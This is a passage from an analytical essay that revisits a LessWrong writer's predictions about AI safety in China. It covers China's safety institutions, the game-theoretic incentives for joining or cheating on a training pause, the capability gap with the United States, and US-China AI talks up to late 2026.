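But the prestige came from people who already had it, not from high salaries for young researchers. Yao had a Turing Award and a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises China's cabinet, chaired the body that in 2021 published ethical norms calling for AI to remain under human control. Fu Ying, who announced CnAISDA internationally, is a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. Singer and colleagues describe academics as a main channel for policy ideas in China, and see CnAISDA as the result of years of positioning by this group.

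They also give a good deal of credit to meetings and statements organised abroad. In their account, the extinction statement and the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, which China attended, helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China, though it ranked below economic growth. Lao Mein had expected little from Western advocates speaking to China. But they could help by inviting Chinese scientists to speak, and those scientists could then raise the subject at home under their own names.

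Even field-building went better than Lao Mein predicted. Anyuan (Concordia AI in English), which the first post describes as doing only field-building, convened safety discussions in China. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, joined the writing team of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio. Lao Mein wrote "I see no field" and feared five more years of the same, but a field emerged sooner. It is hard to say how much of its growth Concordia caused.

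Lao Mein was right that ideas would reach the leadership through Chinese experts and that technical work needed paid posts at respected institutions. Lao Mein's plan depended on private money because the government seemed not to care, but the state paid for many of those posts, at laboratories it already supported. Nobody tried the privately funded plan on a large enough scale to show whether it would have worked, or worked sooner.

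Some of the growth is less substantial than it looks. By mid-2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, while the British institute had started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 employees. BAAI has produced little safety research, although Huang has called for as much investment in handling risks as in development. Zhou's laboratory presents its model SafeWork-R1 as safe by design, but the training method does not obviously differ from the usual one.

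The leadership has at least heard the experts. The official summary of the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues take this as a sign that the group around CnAISDA may be influencing Xi's thinking. They also suspect that the government backed CnAISDA mostly to get a seat in international discussions.

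## Would China join a pause or a treaty?

Lao Mein expected China to refuse any AI-restriction treaty that did not leave it ahead of the United States. The reasoning has roughly four premises, scattered across *AI Safety in China* and comments on both posts.

One of Lao Mein's arguments is that China wants to lead in AI and would not settle for a tie. "To tie is to lose," Lao Mein wrote, and argued that stopping the race now would be the same as losing it, presumably because America was ahead.

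Lao Mein also argued from history. The Century of Humiliation is the Chinese name for the period from the start of the First Opium War in 1839 to the Communist victory in 1949. In those years foreign powers repeatedly defeated China, took territory and forced unequal treaties on it. Lao Mein thought that a country with this memory, on its way to having the world's largest economy, would not accept second place in a world-changing technology.

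Another obstacle, Lao Mein argued, was that Chinese experts did not think the danger was real, and the leadership listens to its experts. In Lao Mein's comparison, a US president might believe that the Saudi king was sincere about the End Times but still refuse to restrict social media on the basis of a prophecy the president did not share.

The last premise is that China would distrust a proposal to pause. Lao Mein told a critic that if Beijing had asked for AI disarmament in 2001, the Americans would have taken it for manipulation or madness. The critic had already said that people in China widely see American export restrictions as an attempt to hold the country back, which is a more concrete reason for distrust. Washington had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American policy had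 settled on slowing China down by limiting its access to chips. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether a pause had the same purpose.

From these premises, Lao Mein concluded that China would demand superiority and might also demand "the US coercing Taiwan into reunification". Lao Mein illustrated Beijing's unpredictability with its failure to import better COVID vaccines before lifting restrictions. Lao Mein also said it might sign within six months anyway, so almost nothing Beijing did could prove the prediction wrong.

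This argument depends mostly on China's leaders not believing that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. If they did believe it, second place would matter much less to them. The Century of Humiliation, the argument's historical premise, supports less than Lao Mein took from it. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also mentions that history, but as the reason China does not want to depend on any foreign power for its industry, a wish that parity would satisfy.

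### Signing and cheating

Lao Mein asked a critic to imagine being in Beijing's position, with Washington sincerely believing that AI will lead to ruin and all the Chinese experts saying that the West has gone crazy. In that position, Lao Mein would get as many concessions as possible, especially on Taiwan, then break the agreement and continue the research, preferably in secret. If the Americans found out, they could hardly retaliate by restarting programmes they expected to destroy the world. They might even go on sharing their best safety research, which China could use to make its models more capable.

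A small table makes this easier to check. The payoffs are invented for illustration, since Lao Mein gave none. Higher numbers are better.

| | United States pauses | United States trains |
|---|---|---|
| **China pauses** | China 1, US 3 | China 0, US −6 |
| **China trains** | China 4, US −8 | China 2, US −10 |

China does better by training than by pausing, whatever the United States does (4 against 1, or 2 against 0). The United States does better by pausing, whatever China does, because it believes that every extra training run makes catastrophe more likely. So China trains, the United States pauses, and China gives up nothing for any concessions it received for signing. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, the usual model of an arms race, in which both sides are tempted to cheat.

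The scenario requires a very unusual American government, because with these payoffs it would pause even without a treaty and stay paused while China overtook it. Hardly any supporter of a pause wants that. A more realistic government would fear a Chinese lead at least as much as a race. If its payoff for pausing alone falls from −8 to −11, its best response to Chinese training is to train as well, and its threat to resume training becomes credible.

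The threat to resume would still not be enough to make Beijing comply. If China cheats and the United States catches it and resumes, China's payoff is 2, compared with only 1 for an honest pause. As long as Beijing prefers an open race to a joint pause, it has no reason to comply, however good the inspectors are. This part of the argument rests on "To tie is to lose".

Now suppose that Beijing prefers a joint pause to a race, so the pause is worth 3 to it. If China's chance of being caught cheating is *d*, and the United States resumes whenever it catches China, cheating is worth 4(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 4 − 2*d*. Complying is better for China once *d* is above one half. Both verification and a credible threat to resume are necessary here, because cheating without consequences is worth 4 even if the Americans always detect it.

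A change in Beijing's beliefs could work without either of them. In the original table, if Beijing sees a probability *p* that its own secret training ends in a catastrophe, which it scores at −26, then cheating against a paused United States is worth 4(1 − *p*) − 26*p*. This drops below 1 when *p* passes 10%, and the threshold would be lower if Beijing scored the catastrophe as worse. On this model, Chinese experts would only have to persuade the leadership that the risk is substantial and that China's own programme is part of it, without becoming as pessimistic as Yudkowsky.

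There is a precedent for cheating: the Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. For AI, the Astral Codex Ten essay suggests tags that let governments track chips' location and use. It says the tags would also help stop the smuggling of American chips into China, so Beijing might well see them as a tool for enforcing export controls. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how a proposed superintelligence treaty would fare in China, finds a good chance that the treaty would struggle because it makes unrealistic assumptions about one-party states.

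### Does Beijing prefer a race to a pause?

In a comment on the first post, johnswentworth argued that a treaty doesn't require China to worry about human extinction. If Beijing sees AI as a threat to stability, then American AI is a threat too. If Washington offered to block the training of big new models if China did the same, Beijing might plausibly be delighted. The two countries' different reasons for stopping would not matter.

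In the table's terms, johnswentworth argued that China ranks a joint pause above a race. Lao Mein answered that China wants "AI hegemony" and has no interest in preserving the status quo. Neither offered evidence about how Chinese leaders rank the two outcomes. The 2023 draft rules somewhat support Lao Mein's view, since Beijing loosened the restrictions on development when they threatened to hold back Chinese companies. China also blocks ChatGPT, so an American chatbot threatens public order there less than johnswentworth's argument requires. The argument would be stronger for AI that could conduct cyberattacks across borders, because censorship can't stop those attacks.

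The critic of the second post saw no evidence that China would pursue superiority to the point of "national suicide", and called the Century of Humiliation a tired trope. The critic also saw a contradiction, because if Chinese elites take ideas seriously, they should respond to coherent reasoning from an American president. The critic thought China might accept a slowdown if the United States verifiably halted its own work and showed that the proposal was not another attempt to suppress Chinese development.

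Lao Mein's views need not contradict each other, because leaders who trust their own experts may take ideas seriously and still ignore a foreign president. The charge of national suicide also fails, since a government that doesn't believe in the danger isn't knowingly risking the country's survival. But the critic was right that Lao Mein had not supported the claim about superiority. Wanting to win a race is common, and it doesn't mean China would reject a verified draw, particularly if it expected to fall further behind otherwise.

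Another commenter, who claimed inside knowledge, thought that the Party leaned towards coordination. This person said there had been discussion of how to respond if artificial general intelligence (AGI) seemed close, and that one option was an immediate nuclear attack to ensure that no person or machine survived. The story is impossible to check. The commenter also made a more useful strategic argument, that the Party expects to win in a world without advanced AI and so gains from stopping AI everywhere. But the commenter allowed that China might do "something more low-key in secret", which is a milder form of Lao Mein's prediction.

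A commenter who had spent more than ten years in Putin's Russia found Lao Mein's account convincing. Russian state media use the 1990s much as Chinese media use the Century of Humiliation, and the commenter expected the Russian military to keep working on AI in secret even if Moscow enforced a treaty on civilian companies. The comparison supports the worry about cheating more than the claim about superiority. The commenter said Russia was far behind in AI, and a country that far behind has little to lose by signing. China had a leading position within reach, so it would lose more from a freeze.

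Taiwan is the least plausible part of the bargain. One reader pointed out that the American advantage in hardware depends heavily on Taiwan, and expected Washington to defend the island more strongly than it had defended Ukraine. Handing over Taiwan would also weaken the treaty, because it might give Beijing the factories it needed to cheat, and Washington could not take the island back if it caught China training in secret. A concession that Washington could withdraw, such as access to chips for civilian use, would give Beijing a reason to keep complying.

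### How far behind was China?

The case for refusing a pause depends partly on whether China could catch up. In April 2023 Lao Mein estimated that Baidu's models were between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and thought that China was "not that far behind". That conclusion was generous given the estimate, because GPT-3 dated from 2020 and OpenAI had just released GPT-4.

Six weeks later, Lao Mein had better evidence. InternLM's developers said it matched GPT-3.5 on a test of general knowledge and came second only to GPT-4 on C-Eval, a Chinese-language benchmark. The Decoder's *With InternLM China enters the race for large language models* reported that the model lagged behind OpenAI's best models in areas such as knowledge retrieval.

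Lao Mein also made a mistake in the *InternLM* post, claiming that the developers had put significant effort into parallelization (splitting the training over many chips) to help get around the American chip ban. Readers objected that the methods were standard and had no obvious connection with the ban. Lao Mein agreed at once, blamed tiredness and could not say where the idea had come from. The error does not affect the test results, but without the claim, the post has no evidence that Chinese engineers were finding ways around the chip controls.

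By the end of 2026, Chinese models are months behind American ones. On Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched American models that are no longer the strongest Anthropic and OpenAI have. China is further behind in computing power. The Astral Codex Ten essay gave the United States a tenfold advantage in 2025. It described a Chinese strategy of "fast follow": accept a lag of one or two years in models for about a decade, catch up in chip production, and try to win by using AI widely in factories, robots and weapons.

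The essay bases this account mostly on personal conversations. If it is right, China wants to win, as Lao Mein said, but can accept second place in the most capable models for quite a while. The essay takes this patience as a sign that the Chinese "don't really believe" in superintelligence, with the exception of Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek. That fits Lao Mein's premise that they don't believe in it. The gap has narrowed since then, so Beijing would lose less from a freeze, but cheating would be more dangerous for Washington because a secret Chinese project would have less catching up to do.

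In 2025, LessWrong users argued about how badly they had misjudged China and AI. In *Why were we wrong about China and AI?*, the user thedudeabides collected predictions that had underrated China and accused the forum of never admitting its mistakes. The AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy had seen "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries", and the user Eva_B had written that China had neither the resources nor any interest in competing with the United States on AGI. The post also listed bad predictions by Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz, and included Lao Mein in a short list headed "Good Predictions / Open-mindedness".

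Some of the accused defended themselves fairly well. Leahy replied that his remark was two years old, that only American companies had been driving the race at the time, and that the world had since got worse. The user garrison said he had only denied that a particular American report contained evidence of a Chinese race to AGI. He conceded that a comment he had once shared, which said China had no interest in an AI arms race, had held up less well. Others asked for evidence that Chinese companies or the Party wanted AGI at all, since they might only want useful AI and to avoid falling behind.

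Lao Mein deserves some credit for expecting China to compete. But the dispute was mainly about capability, and a country can build excellent models and still be willing to stop if its rival does. One reader told thedudeabides that people had been wrong about how far behind China was, but that it was still only a theory that China would refuse to follow a Western pause. thedudeabides accepted that China's readiness to pause was "not entirely knowable".

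### What Beijing has agreed to

China has made many diplomatic statements about AI since the two posts. In October 2023 it published a Global AI Governance Initiative, which says that AI should always remain under human control. It also opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to obstruct other countries' AI development, an obvious reference to the chip controls. In November, just within Lao Mein's six months, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of possible catastrophic harm from advanced AI. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, but none of these documents limits what anyone may train.

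Talks with the United States have followed a similar course. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi and President Trump agreed on a new round of AI safety talks in Beijing in May 2026. Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that former American officials argued such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That also gives Beijing a reason to be careful about what it discloses.

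On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. He kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described mistrust and accusations of AI theft as obstacles, but Beijing agreed within a week. During Xi's state visit to Washington, the two countries settled on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

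The speed of this agreement counts against the Saudi comparison. An American government raised the dangers of AI, and Beijing treated the subject as ordinary diplomacy, even with the chip controls still in place. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) shows that China also welcomed the dialogue publicly. But Beijing gave up very little. The agreement includes no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes. A week before the November talks were due in Shenzhen, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. As of 17 November, public statements still left out who would staff the incident channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*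 (2026).

These talks don't test Lao Mein's prediction about a treaty, because the published terms contain no American offer of a mutual pause. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Lao Mein attributed an unwillingness to accept a draw to China, but it is at least as evident in Washington.

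China is also preparing binding rules of its own. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. But the draft concerns who may obtain Chinese technology abroad, so a Chinese company could comply with it and still train the world's largest model at home.
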